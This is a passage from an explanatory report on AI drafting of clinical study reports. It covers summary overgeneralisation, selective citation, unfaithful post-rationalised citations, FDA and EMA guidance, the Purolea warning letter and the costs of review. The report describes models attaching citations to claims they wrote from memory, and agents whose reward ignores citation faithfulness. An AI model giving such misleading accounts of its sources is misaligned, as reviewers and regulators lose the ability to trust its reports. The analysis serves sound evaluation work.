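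Models also leave out the words that limit a claim. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B stated broader conclusions than the originals in 26–73% of cases, while Claude models did so least. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of medical articles as in expert summaries of the same articles. Telling the model to avoid inaccuracies often raised the rate of broader conclusions, in DeepSeek's case from 26% to 67%.

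These figures include some harmless changes. Peters and Chin-Yee counted "the drug reduces pain" as a broader claim than "the drug reduced pain", because the present tense extends the result from the patients in the trial to patients in general. Many readers would barely notice the difference, though a reviewer of promotional material might notice it.

### Choosing which papers to cite

A draft can become one-sided when the model selects the evidence, before it starts writing. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, took 20 questions from new Cochrane reviews and asked three chatbots for answers with citations to clinical studies. On average, an answer cited 39.2% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included. The figure was 63.1% for GPT-5.5, 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low figure doesn't prove bias, because a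 short answer doesn't need to cite every study. But two companies using different tools could cite largely different evidence on the same question, even if every citation in both documents passed its check.

A tool can also fail to cite relevant papers that its search found. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), a search returned about 3.5 relevant passages per question, and GPT-4o cited 48.5% of them. The passages it cited covered 30.6% of the statements that experts considered essential, compared with 40.7% for all the passages the search returned.

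Some of this selection seems to be systematic. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) examined which of 120 papers GPT-5 mini preferred to cite, before and after eleven models rewrote the titles and abstracts. The preferences persisted, so they probably depend more on what a paper reports than on its wording. This doesn't establish a preference for favourable results, but if a model has one, running it again won't recover the papers it tends to omit.

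### Checks that start from the evidence

Finding an omission, such as the dose analysis that AutoIND left out, means starting from the source. Asking a model whether anything is missing works badly. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one altered copy, and asked model judges to score the notes against a transcript of the consultation. The judges scored the altered copy lower in 79–94% of pairs when the alteration added or changed content, but in only 50–63% when it removed a fact, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

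Telling the judges to check for completeness mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. Two of the designs with this instruction flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. All of these judges had to answer without extended reasoning, so the results may understate what current models can do. The pattern also appears outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that models detected insertions far more reliably than deletions, even when given both versions of the document.

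Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question about omissions gives the model nothing specific to check. They got better results by having software list the facts in the transcript and check each one against the note. One version did this in a single prompt, catching 36.9% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagging 6.2% of complete notes. A version with separate steps caught 24.6%, wrongly flagged 2.7%, and identified the missing fact. Both missed most omissions and did worst when a fact missing from one section of the note appeared under another heading.

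This approach should be easier with a trial than with a conversation because the tables already list the facts. For the invented trial, ordinary code could check whether the result in each row of the safety tables appears in the draft. It would find that the summary omits liver enzymes.

Deciding which rows matter is difficult, since no summary can include them all. Suppose the company requires the summary to mention every adverse event that affected at least 5% of patients in either group. The liver result, at 4.2%, is below that threshold, so the misleading summary would pass. A second rule could flag any event that was much more common on the drug than on placebo. With hundreds of rows, though, some large differences will arise by chance, and a physician has to decide which ones to mention.

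Lin and colleagues instead trained a system, OmitEHR, on 5,000 hospital admissions to learn which sentences in the notes clinicians had covered in their own summaries. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences a clinician would most likely cover, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers them. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance. An omission counted if either of the two clinicians confirmed it, so requiring both to agree would give a lower count.

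If a drug company trained a similar system on its past reports, the system would learn past writers' habits, including any habit of playing down harms. It might also rank a new kind of harm low because it never appeared in earlier reports. Explicit rules look like the better starting point for safety results.

### Text written from memory

A correct citation can also mislead readers about where a claim came from. Suppose a model learned the published results of the running example's trial during training. When asked about the drug's safety, it writes "12 of 240" from its training, then searches the retrieved passages and attaches one that contains the same figure. The passage supports the claim, but the model didn't use it to write the sentence.

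A model can cite a document that supports a statement even though the document had no effect on what the model wrote. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It defines a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Checking whether the document supports the statement tests only the second of these conditions.

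Nobody can directly observe a cited document's causal effect on a model's statement, so Wallat and colleagues propose two tests that a faithful citation should pass. First, changing the relevant information in the document should change the statement, unless the model reaches the same statement another way. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations if the answer stays the same.

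The second test used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer had trained to cite sources. After the model had answered a question, the researchers copied a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a document that said nothing useful about it, then asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

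The paper's abstract describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, which overstates the result. The figure is the share of planted phrases that received a citation, and ordinary documents contain no planted phrases. The test also shows only that the citation moved. The model could have taken the answer from the right passage and then cited the wrong one.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They added a control that the original lacked by measuring how often the model cited the same document with nothing planted in it. In their main test, the planted phrase drew the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web text.

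The control matters because a raw rate can be meaningless. When Khan and Bhuyan planted phrases in passages that the model was already citing for another sentence, 79–90% of the new answers cited those passages somewhere. Without the phrases, 100% of answers did, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen only passages that the model already cited. They also tested three search agents whose developers had trained the same model further by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. This isn't surprising, since an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward.

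### Editing and removing the source

A tester can check more directly whether the model relied on a source by changing a fact in it. In the running example, the tester could change 12 to 17 in a copy of the table, along with the percentage and every other mention, and have the model write the sentence again. If the model writes 17, it used the table, and if it still writes 12, the number came from somewhere else.

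Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They changed numbers, mostly dates, in the passages and repeated up to 800 questions per model. The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen family, this share generally rose with model size, perhaps because larger models remember more. In four of the six models, at least 89% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

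The rate for the 14-billion-parameter model rose with the size of the edit. It was 8.5% when the researchers moved dates by 2–5 years, 13.3% with their usual edits of 18–40 years, and 17.6% with edits of more than a century. The model seems to have relied more on its memory as the source became less plausible. In about a quarter of cases, it gave both the altered figure and the original, with a warning that the source looked wrong, which the test hadn't allowed for. A medical writer would probably prefer this to either figure alone.

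An early version of the test also roughly doubled the rates by mistake, because the software had edited the passages but not their titles. A model could read the original date in a heading and appear to have remembered it. A company that tries this test on a clinical study report would have to change the synopsis, the tables and the footnotes together.

Abbas and colleagues also report that automated support checks did no better than chance at picking out the claims written from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound for ordinary use, but it doesn't fit their experiment, in which the edited passages contradicted every claim from memory. A good checker should have detected the contradictions. The small model they used evidently didn't, so this result may have more to do with how poorly that model handled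 numbers.

Removing the source is a simpler test. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes one document at a time from the model's input and checks whether the answer or its citations change. This can miss the source of a fact, because the same fact often appears in several places. If the synopsis and a table both give 12 of 240, removing the table changes nothing, even if the model had copied the number from it. Abbas and colleagues found that measures based on removing one passage only weakly identified which claims came from the model's memory, scoring 0.54–0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

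A better signal was how much the sources changed the model's confidence in the disputed number, but it averaged only 0.79. It mainly detects whether the model can produce a fact without the sources, and a model that can do so may still take the fact from them. One model could produce the right number without any sources for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of those.

The models in these editing tests were much smaller than the ones companies now use, and most of the questions were about well-known facts. A model can't have been trained on the results of an unpublished trial, so this failure should be rare for the tables behind a CSR. It is more likely in a Clinical Overview or promotional material that cites famous trials.

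### Whether it matters if the source supports the claim

One view is that it doesn't matter where the model got a claim, as long as the cited source supports it. If the table shows 12 of 240, a sentence reporting that figure is true wherever the model got it. Human writers often remember a result and look up the reference later, and nobody objects as long as the reference is right. A regulator wants to know whether the data support the statement, and a support check can establish that without explaining how the model works. Khan and Bhuyan raise a related objection to their own test. Once they have planted the words of a claim in a passage, the passage does contain them, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

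Wallat and colleagues argue that unfaithful citations create misplaced trust. Sources in medicine and law can be so complex that a simple check misses a problem, and a reader who believes the model worked from the cited document will probably look less closely. Abbas and colleagues add that a passage chosen because it agrees with a claim does little to confirm the claim.

A model that relies on memory can also miss changes in the evidence. After the site reports the thirteenth patient, the model may keep writing 12 instead of 13 and cite the new table for it. A support check should catch that error, but only if somebody runs it again on the new draft.

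Once someone has checked a claim against a sound source, faithfulness (whether the tool actually took the claim from that source) matters little. It matters more for predicting how the tool will perform on unchecked claims. A tool that ignores its sources can still score well on a test of well-known facts, because its memory usually matches the sources, and then fail on new results, which make up most of a drug application. A company can test for this in advance by changing a few numbers in a copy of its tables and checking whether the new numbers appear in the draft. In the ledger, it is safer to record that a source supports a claim than that the claim came from it, unless ordinary code copied the value.

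## Human review and the duty to approve

When a language model drafts a clinical study report, the company that submits it is still responsible for every statement in it. The claim ledger can list a model as the author, but a person has to sign the approval. Regulators have said little about how thoroughly that person must check the text.

### FDA's draft guidance

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) recommends a seven-step process for assessing AI models that produce information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company first states the question the model helps to answer, then defines the context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope. It then assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model can be trusted in that role, carries out the plan,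 documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate. The draft recommends stricter tests and more documentation for riskier uses.

Most AI drafting falls outside FDA's guidance, which excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as "drafting/writing a regulatory submission". The exclusion covers only uses that do not affect patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study's results, so a company can't assume it covers all drafting.

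In the running example, suppose a model turns the table row for serious adverse events into a sentence, and a writer checks the sentence against the table. The exclusion probably applies, because the sentence only repeats a result already in the table. If a model instead reads the case report forms and decides which events were serious, it helps produce the figure of 12, so the guidance applies.

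A Clinical Overview is harder to classify. A model might write that the two rates are comparable, or leave the liver results out of the safety summary. An assessor who relied on that text could misjudge the drug, and the condition also covers patients' safety. It therefore seems weak to argue that the results are still reliable because the trial's data haven't changed. Whether drafting affects safety also depends on whether somebody catches the model's errors, and the company can't know that when it decides to use the tool. FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early.

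A document that falls outside the guidance must still meet the existing rules on what a submission must contain and on electronic records and signatures, however the company wrote the text. The guidance contains only recommendations, and the exclusion means that FDA offers none for these uses.

The guidance seems to have remained a draft for at least 21 months. FDA's drug centre calls it a draft on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, as does IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026), last updated on 22 October 2026. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the centre has added AI to its planned guidance topics for this year.

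*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have all left, although the acting commissioner says AI is still a top priority. Anyone looking for a final version may also need to search for "super intelligence", which FDA (2026) now uses in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.

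### The joint principles and EMA's plans

In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten short principles in *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026). The principles cover AI that generates or analyses evidence and don't mention drafting, so they may not apply to a tool that only puts tables into words either. Three of them would still be useful to a medical writing department.

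One calls for a well-defined context of use. For the invented trial, it could read: "The tool drafts the safety results from the final tables but does not write conclusions. A medical writer checks every statement." Test results for the tool apply only to the use defined here. If the team later uses the same tool for a Clinical Overview, the results from CSRs no longer apply.

Another principle is that companies should document where data came from, how they processed them and what analytical decisions they made, in enough detail for someone else to trace and verify. The principles don't prescribe a format. A claim ledger would supply much of this documentation for the text, because each entry already holds the source version, the checks and the approvals.

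Under a third, companies should assess the complete system, including how people and the AI work together. For a drafting tool, that means counting the errors that remain after the writer and the reviewer have finished. The AutoIND study scored drafts before anyone corrected them, so it measured only part of the system.

EMA is still working on more specific guidance for clinical development. At a meeting in February 2026, drug industry associations asked regulators which uses of generative AI in submissions are acceptable and when a company should disclose them. According to EMA's notes (2026), regulators had no position yet. They warned that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context, and that sponsors and applicants are ultimately responsible.

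As of June, the EMA was still scoping and drafting its guidance on AI in clinical development (EMA, 2026). A concept paper will go out for public comment first, and the agency aims to complete the guidance in 2027. Participants discussed covering applications both to run trials and to sell drugs. Separate guidance on AI in drug safety monitoring should go out for comment in spring 2027.

Neither is certain to cover drafting, but regulators know that companies use AI for it. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a law firm's summary of recent developments, lists drafting submissions and answering regulators' questions among the new uses of generative AI under discussion. A proposed EU law, the Biotech Act, would also require EMA to write AI guidance in several areas, including clinical trials and authorisation procedures.

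### The Purolea letter

FDA's plainest statement about human review is in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April to a small maker of homeopathic drugs. FDA inspected the company's plant in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025. The investigator found insects and filth, and the company had released its drugs without testing them for microbes. It also sold remedies for shingles and genital herpes that FDA had never approved.

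Purolea's owner told the investigators that the company used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its drug specifications, its procedures, and its master production or control records, which set out how to make each product.

A drug manufacturer must have a quality unit, which under 21 CFR 211.22(c) must approve or reject procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. FDA wrote that Purolea had to review the generated documents for accuracy and compliance with manufacturing rules, and that its failure to do so violated 211.22(c). Under neighbouring rules, the quality unit had also failed to ensure that the company established and followed procedures, that anybody reviewed batch records before release, or that production controls were adequate.

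The letter also describes what FDA calls "overreliance" on AI. Purolea distributed its products without first validating its manufacturing process, that is, showing that the process consistently makes the drug to specification. The owner replied that she hadn't known the law required validation, because the AI agent never told her. A careful review of each generated document might not have revealed the gap. Like the dose analysis missing from AutoIND's drafts, it was an omission that only somebody who already knew the requirement would have noticed.

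Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI in that work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The FDA's warning letter to the company is the fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). A lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the action does not mean the agency opposes AI. The letter supports that reading, since it sets requirements for using AI "as an aid in document creation" and does not prohibit its use.

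### What carries over to medical writing

Part 211 governs the manufacture of finished drugs, so 211.22(c) does not require anyone to approve a clinical study report. The closest overlap with medical writing is the manufacturing section of a drug application, which contains the kind of specifications that Purolea's agents wrote.

The letter is also weak evidence of what FDA would do about an unreviewed CSR. Purolea had so many other violations that it would surely have received a warning even if it hadn't used AI. And because Purolea apparently reviewed none of the generated documents, FDA had no reason to say how much review is enough. A sponsor can't learn from the letter whether staff may read only the 134 statements, out of 2,000, that a checker flagged.

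The part about responsibility probably does carry over. FDA treated the generated documents as the company's own and did not accept the agent's lack of warning as an excuse, and EMA's remark about sponsors and applicants supports the same conclusion. A sponsor that submitted "12 of 240" when its own table showed 13 would be unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming its drafting tool.

The case also shows that approval takes expertise as well as attention. A reviewer who only compares sentences with tables has no reason to ask why a safety summary doesn't mention the liver, but a physician who knows the drug class might.

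### Do source links help people check?

Source links make checking easier, but it is less clear whether they improve it. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested one design with 46 clinicians, from medical students to senior doctors. When a participant clicked a sentence in an AI-written summary of a patient's history, the original note opened beside it with the matching sentence highlighted. The study used two invented patient records and ran over Zoom between November 2023 and January 2024, in sessions of about 30 minutes.

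The clinicians gave the system a mean score of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey on which about 68 is usually considered average. Asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 gave a 9 or 10, 18 gave a 7 or 8, and 6 gave a lower score, for a net promoter score of 35 (the percentage of high scores minus the percentage of low ones). Several participants said that with document-level citations they still have to scroll through a long note to find the right line.

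These scores measure satisfaction. The study did not measure how long checking took, whether the clinicians' judgements were right, or whether they noticed unsupported statements. Parambath and colleagues say it cannot show whether the links help people find errors. The study also had no comparison group with ordinary citations. The summaries had already been refined using clinicians' feedback, so there may have been few errors left to find. All three authors hold equity in Abstractive Health, which developed the interface.

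How the software makes its links is a reason for caution. It converts each sentence into a numerical representation of its meaning, finds the most similar sentence in the note, and labels the match "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70 out of a maximum of 1. The developers chose that threshold by reviewing matches themselves, without formal validation.

A sentence can resemble a claim without supporting it. For example, a sentence about severe events would very likely pass as a match for one about serious events. The software also highlights only one sentence, even when the summary combines several from the same note. A reader who sees a close match may not read on to find a sentence that qualifies it.

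One participant said that seeing the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary". That helps if the summary is right, but if it is wrong, the link could lead a reader to accept a sentence she would otherwise have checked more carefully. A link can also reassure people who never open it, because it suggests that the text has already been matched to a source. The study can't establish how strong either effect is.

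The participants also wanted to check selectively, choosing statements that were clinically important or unexpected. That is a sensible way to read an unfamiliar patient's history, but it catches obvious errors more reliably than plausible ones. A reviewer would click through to the source at once if the draft CSR reported serious adverse events in 112 of 240 patients, but she would probably read on if it reported 11 instead of 12.

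### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company could measure these effects on its own staff by planting the same 40 errors in three copies of an old report: one with no links, one with correct links, and one in which the links for the planted errors lead to a similar but wrong row. Different reviewers would check each copy. If correct links help, reviewers should find more errors with them than without. If reviewers find fewer errors with the wrong links than with none, they are trusting the links more than they should.

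One reviewer's score would still be imprecise. A reviewer who found 32 of the 40 errors would have a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 90%. Having several reviewers check each copy would give a better estimate and show how much individuals differ.

The same method can test whether reviewers rely too much on an AI checker. The company would give one group the report with the checker's flags and another group the report alone. Both versions would include some errors that the checker had missed, and the company would compare how many of these each group finds. Reviewers who see the flags may assume that everything else has been checked. They may also start to dismiss correct flags after many false alarms, a real risk when only about 27% of the flags are right.

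It is safer to plant false numbers in an old report than in a live one, because a number that somebody forgot to remove from a live report could end up in a submission.

### The cost of review

The labour depends on how many statements people read and how long each one takes. The following estimates use the invented report and these assumptions:

- The report has 2,000 statements, of which 40 are unsupported.
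- Checking a statement takes 2.5 minutes, roughly the pace of the clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact.
- A reviewer recognises 80% of the unsupported statements she checks and never rejects a good one.
- There are 400 high-risk statements, such as the main results, safety findings, comparisons and conclusions. They contain 20 of the 40 unsupported statements.
- The automatic checker has the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as before, so it flags 134 statements, 36 of them correctly.

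The number of errors left is then

$$\text{errors left} = 40 - 0.8 \times \text{unsupported statements that the reviewer checks}$$

In risk-based sampling, the reviewer checks all 400 high-risk statements and a random tenth of the other 1,600.

| Method | Statements checked | Hours | Minutes per statement in the report | Errors left, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2,000 | 83 | 2.5 | 8 |
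| Risk-based sampling | 560 | 23 | 0.7 | about 22 |
| Flagged statements only | 134 | 6 | 0.2 | about 11 |
| All high-risk statements, plus flags among the rest | 497 | 21 | 0.6 | about 10 |

On these assumptions, checking only the flagged statements takes about a fifteenth as long as a full review and leaves three more errors. Sampling does worst because it skips 90% of the ordinary statements, including about 18 of the 20 that contain errors. A random sample is better suited to estimating how many errors remain than to removing them, and this one is small even for estimating. There is about a 19% chance that the reviewer would find no errors in the sampled tenth and conclude that the other 1,440 statements were clean. If any error found in the sample triggered a full review, the company would need one about four times in five and would lose most of the time saved.

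The 80% catch rate is a guess, and the comparison depends heavily on it. Biostatisticians in the PROVE test found fewer than half of the planted errors, though they had an hour at most. At a catch rate of 50%, a full review would leave 20 errors and a review of the flags alone would leave 22, so the full review would take nearly 78 more hours to remove only two more errors.

Reviewers may also catch a different share of the errors with each method. In a full review, only one in 50 statements is wrong, and it is hard to stay alert for 83 hours when errors are that rare. Among the flagged statements, about one in four is wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors among the flagged statements but less than 72% in a full review, the full review misses more errors than checking only the flagged statements.

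The case for checking only flagged statements depends just as heavily on the checker. If its sensitivity on the company's own reports were 60% instead of 90%, this method would leave about 21 errors. Reading all the high-risk statements as well would leave about 14, mostly in less important places. This seems worth the extra 15 hours, particularly for a company that hasn't tested its checker on many real errors.

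### Showing the flags first or last

A full review could add little if reviewers rely too much on the flags. Suppose a reviewer reads all 2,000 statements with the flags visible. She catches 80% of the flagged errors but only 20% of the four that the checker missed, because she assumes it has dealt with the unflagged statements. She finds about 30 errors and leaves 10. Reading only the flagged statements would give almost the same result in six hours instead of 83.

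Reviewing the report before seeing the flags can reduce this problem. She finds 32 errors in this first review. The software then shows her its flags on the statements she passed, about 98 false alarms and 7 real errors. Checking these takes another four and a half hours. If she recognises 80% of the 7 real errors, about two errors remain in the whole report. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that she and the software miss different things, when some claims are difficult for both. People are also reluctant to reverse their own decisions. Even so, the second step seems worth the extra time.

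Drafting software can also save time without leaving any statement unchecked. If 1,200 of the statements are plain numbers with a ledger entry that names the table cell, ordinary code can compare each number with its cell, and a person has to check only the other 800, which takes about 33 hours. If faster links cut each check to 90 seconds, a full review would take 50 hours, but somebody would have to measure that saving.

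Merck reports an average of 80 hours for a first draft, including human review, which is slightly less than the 83 hours in this estimate. Its reports may contain fewer statements, its reviewers may work faster, or they may not trace every statement to its source, but the published figures don't show which.

None of these estimates includes the time needed to search for omissions such as the missing liver result. That search starts from the safety tables instead of the text, so the company has to budget time for it separately.

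### What the approver signs for

On the sample signature page in ICH's format for CSRs, the signer confirms that they have read the report and that, to the best of their knowledge, it accurately describes the trial. A physician who has read only the flagged statements can't honestly sign that. Reading the whole report is much quicker than tracing every statement to its source. At 200 words a minute, 2,000 statements of 20 words each take a little over three hours. Reading won't catch a miscopied number, but it can reveal contradictions, odd emphasis and conclusions that go beyond the results, which are the problems a physician is best placed to judge.

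A physician who signs a document relies partly on other people's work. Even before AI, she relied on the writer and the quality reviewer to have compared the numbers with the tables. Software may now do some of these checks. If the ledger shows which statements a model passed without anyone reading the source, she can decide which ones to recheck.

The sponsor's reviewer shouldn't count on the regulator to catch errors she misses. FDA staff have a language model, Elsa, which Bilodeau describes as a tool for support tasks such as writing and summarising reports. An assessor who starts from a summary may never compare the original sentence with its table, so the sponsor's reviewer may be the last person to do so.

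Software can also make approval too easy. If a physician can approve 2,000 entries with one click, the ledger will show a valid signature for each, all made in the same second. An inspector could reasonably question whether she had read every entry.

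## Whether checking keeps pace with writing

Merck's drafting software writes 14 sections of a clinical study report in about five minutes, while a person would need about 83 hours to trace 2,000 statements to their sources. Doubling the software's speed would save two and a half minutes, so companies can save much more time by speeding up the checking. The obvious way to do that is with another language model. Whether this is safe depends on how well models recognise mistakes in text that models wrote, and on whether that ability improves as fast as their writing does.

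### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a system produces correct outputs and how well it recognises them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure it by letting a checker filter a writer's outputs:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the writer, $g$ is the checker, and $J(f)$ is the average quality of the writer's outputs. The checker gives each output a score, $\hat{u}_g$, and the function $w$ turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The gap is the average quality of the outputs the checker keeps, minus the average quality of all of them. If $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap measures how much average quality rises when the model checks its own work.

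Suppose a model drafts the sentence about serious adverse events 100 times and gets it right 80 times. The checker keeps 76 of the right versions and 4 of the wrong ones, so 95% of what it keeps is right. The gap is the increase from 80% to 95%, or 15 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides this increase by the largest possible increase, here 20 points, to give 75%. The relative gap is more useful when a model's drafts are already mostly right. If 40 of a report's 2,000 statements are unsupported, even a perfect checker can raise the share of supported statements by only two points, from 98% to 100%.

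On maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers. When models used the most reliable checking method, explaining their reasoning and then giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train them, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. When Song and colleagues paired different models, a stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

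The results also depended on the task. On small sudoku puzzles, checking raised one large model's accuracy from 9% to about 26%, but most models gained nothing. On general-knowledge questions, the gain from checking was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, including one that answered 41% correctly.

### What "keeping pace" could mean

Someone who says that checking is converging with writing could mean any of three things:

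- A model checks no better than it writes, so it gains nothing by reviewing its own draft.
- Checkers catch up with writers, so that today's checkers find as large a share of a new model's mistakes as earlier checkers found of an older model's.
- The cost of checking falls as fast as the cost of writing.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, a company might have a very cheap checker that misses most of its new drafting model's mistakes.

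### Why checking might stay easier

The best-known argument that checking is easier comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, whose 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* points out that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese summary of the essay, lists five conditions that make checking easy: the task has an objective answer, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely reflects real quality, and the check can rank answers rather than only pass or fail them.

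"12 of 240 patients" meets most of these conditions, while "well tolerated" fails the first. Preparation can also make a task easier to check. An answer key does this for a maths competition, tests do it for software, and a claim ledger that names the table, row and column does it for a clinical study report.

Checking one claim against one passage also takes fewer decisions than writing, because the writer of a Clinical Overview has to choose among hundreds of papers, weigh them and find the right words. Saglain's models judged biomedical claims more accurately when they were given the right abstracts than when they had to find them.

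For a whole document, however, checking can take longer than writing. According to NOTA6, Wei's essay gives fact-checking an article as an example. A medical report is similar because the checker has to go through every claim, and searching for omissions takes even longer. Some checks also save no work. Wei's short summary, reproduced in OKX, says that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is nearly as much work as adding them. Likewise, a program that checks "5.0%" has to redo the division, which matters little only because division takes little computation.

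### Recognising a fact before producing it

Some experimental evidence suggests that models learn to recognise a fact as true before they can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found this when they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. When training moved on to other subjects, the models kept the ability to recognise the facts longer than the ability to produce them.

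Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4. When they asked it for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

By contrast, Song and colleagues found a near-zero gap on general-knowledge questions, but they had each model judge its own answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers. The error that leads a model to write a wrong answer will probably lead it to accept that answer too. Together, the results suggest that a model judges other people's statements better than its own.

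When facts changed, models had trouble recognizing that the old answer was now wrong. After Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer, the models wrote the new answer but accepted both it and the old one as correct. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A checker that relied on memory might similarly accept both 12 and 13 patients after the site reports the thirteenth. Giving the checker the current table should help, but the study didn't test models with sources in front of them.

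### Why it might not

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that models can write well without the understanding a person would need to write equally well. On 10 of 13 language tasks, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 matched or beat people at writing an answer but did worse at picking the right one from a list. The models fell further behind people when the wrong answers were only subtly wrong. GPT-4 always picked the correct summary of a news article when the other summaries were far off topic, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors, while people remained accurate in both cases.

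The models are old, and newer ones would surely do better. The result still matters for medical writing because the errors in a good draft are subtle, such as "severe" in place of "serious". A model's fluent draft is also no evidence that the model could find the mistakes in it.

Asking a model to review its own work can make the work worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again.

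| Model and questions | First answer correct | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

The models couldn't reliably tell whether an answer was right, and on the maths questions GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop self-correction as soon as an answer was right, GPT-4's maths score rose to 97.5%. Some earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction because they used the answer key this way, which a company drafting a new report cannot do.

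The wording of the request also mattered. With a neutral instruction to verify the answer and explain, GPT-4 Turbo's maths score fell by only half a point, or one question out of 200. Asking a model to find problems probably encourages it to change something even when nothing is wrong. In medical writing, it therefore seems safer for a checker to flag a sentence and leave the text unchanged until somebody has looked at the source.

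### Models that check while they write

Tests on newer models give a different reason why self-review adds little. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of questions and measured how much more often an answer was right once a checker had accepted it. The strongest models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, a little from checking answers by related models, and most from checking answers by models from other families.

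This appears to contradict Song and colleagues, who found that self-checking became more useful as models got larger. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude measure, but the explanation is plausible. It would mean that a gap of zero can be a good sign, because the model has already removed the mistakes it can detect. Asking it to check again would then be unlikely to help, because it doesn't detect the mistakes that remain.

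Checkers were most useful in maths and logic, and least useful for questions about science and general knowledge, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Checking whether a source supports a claim may fall somewhere in between, because the source supplies much of the knowledge, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Better writers make subtler mistakes

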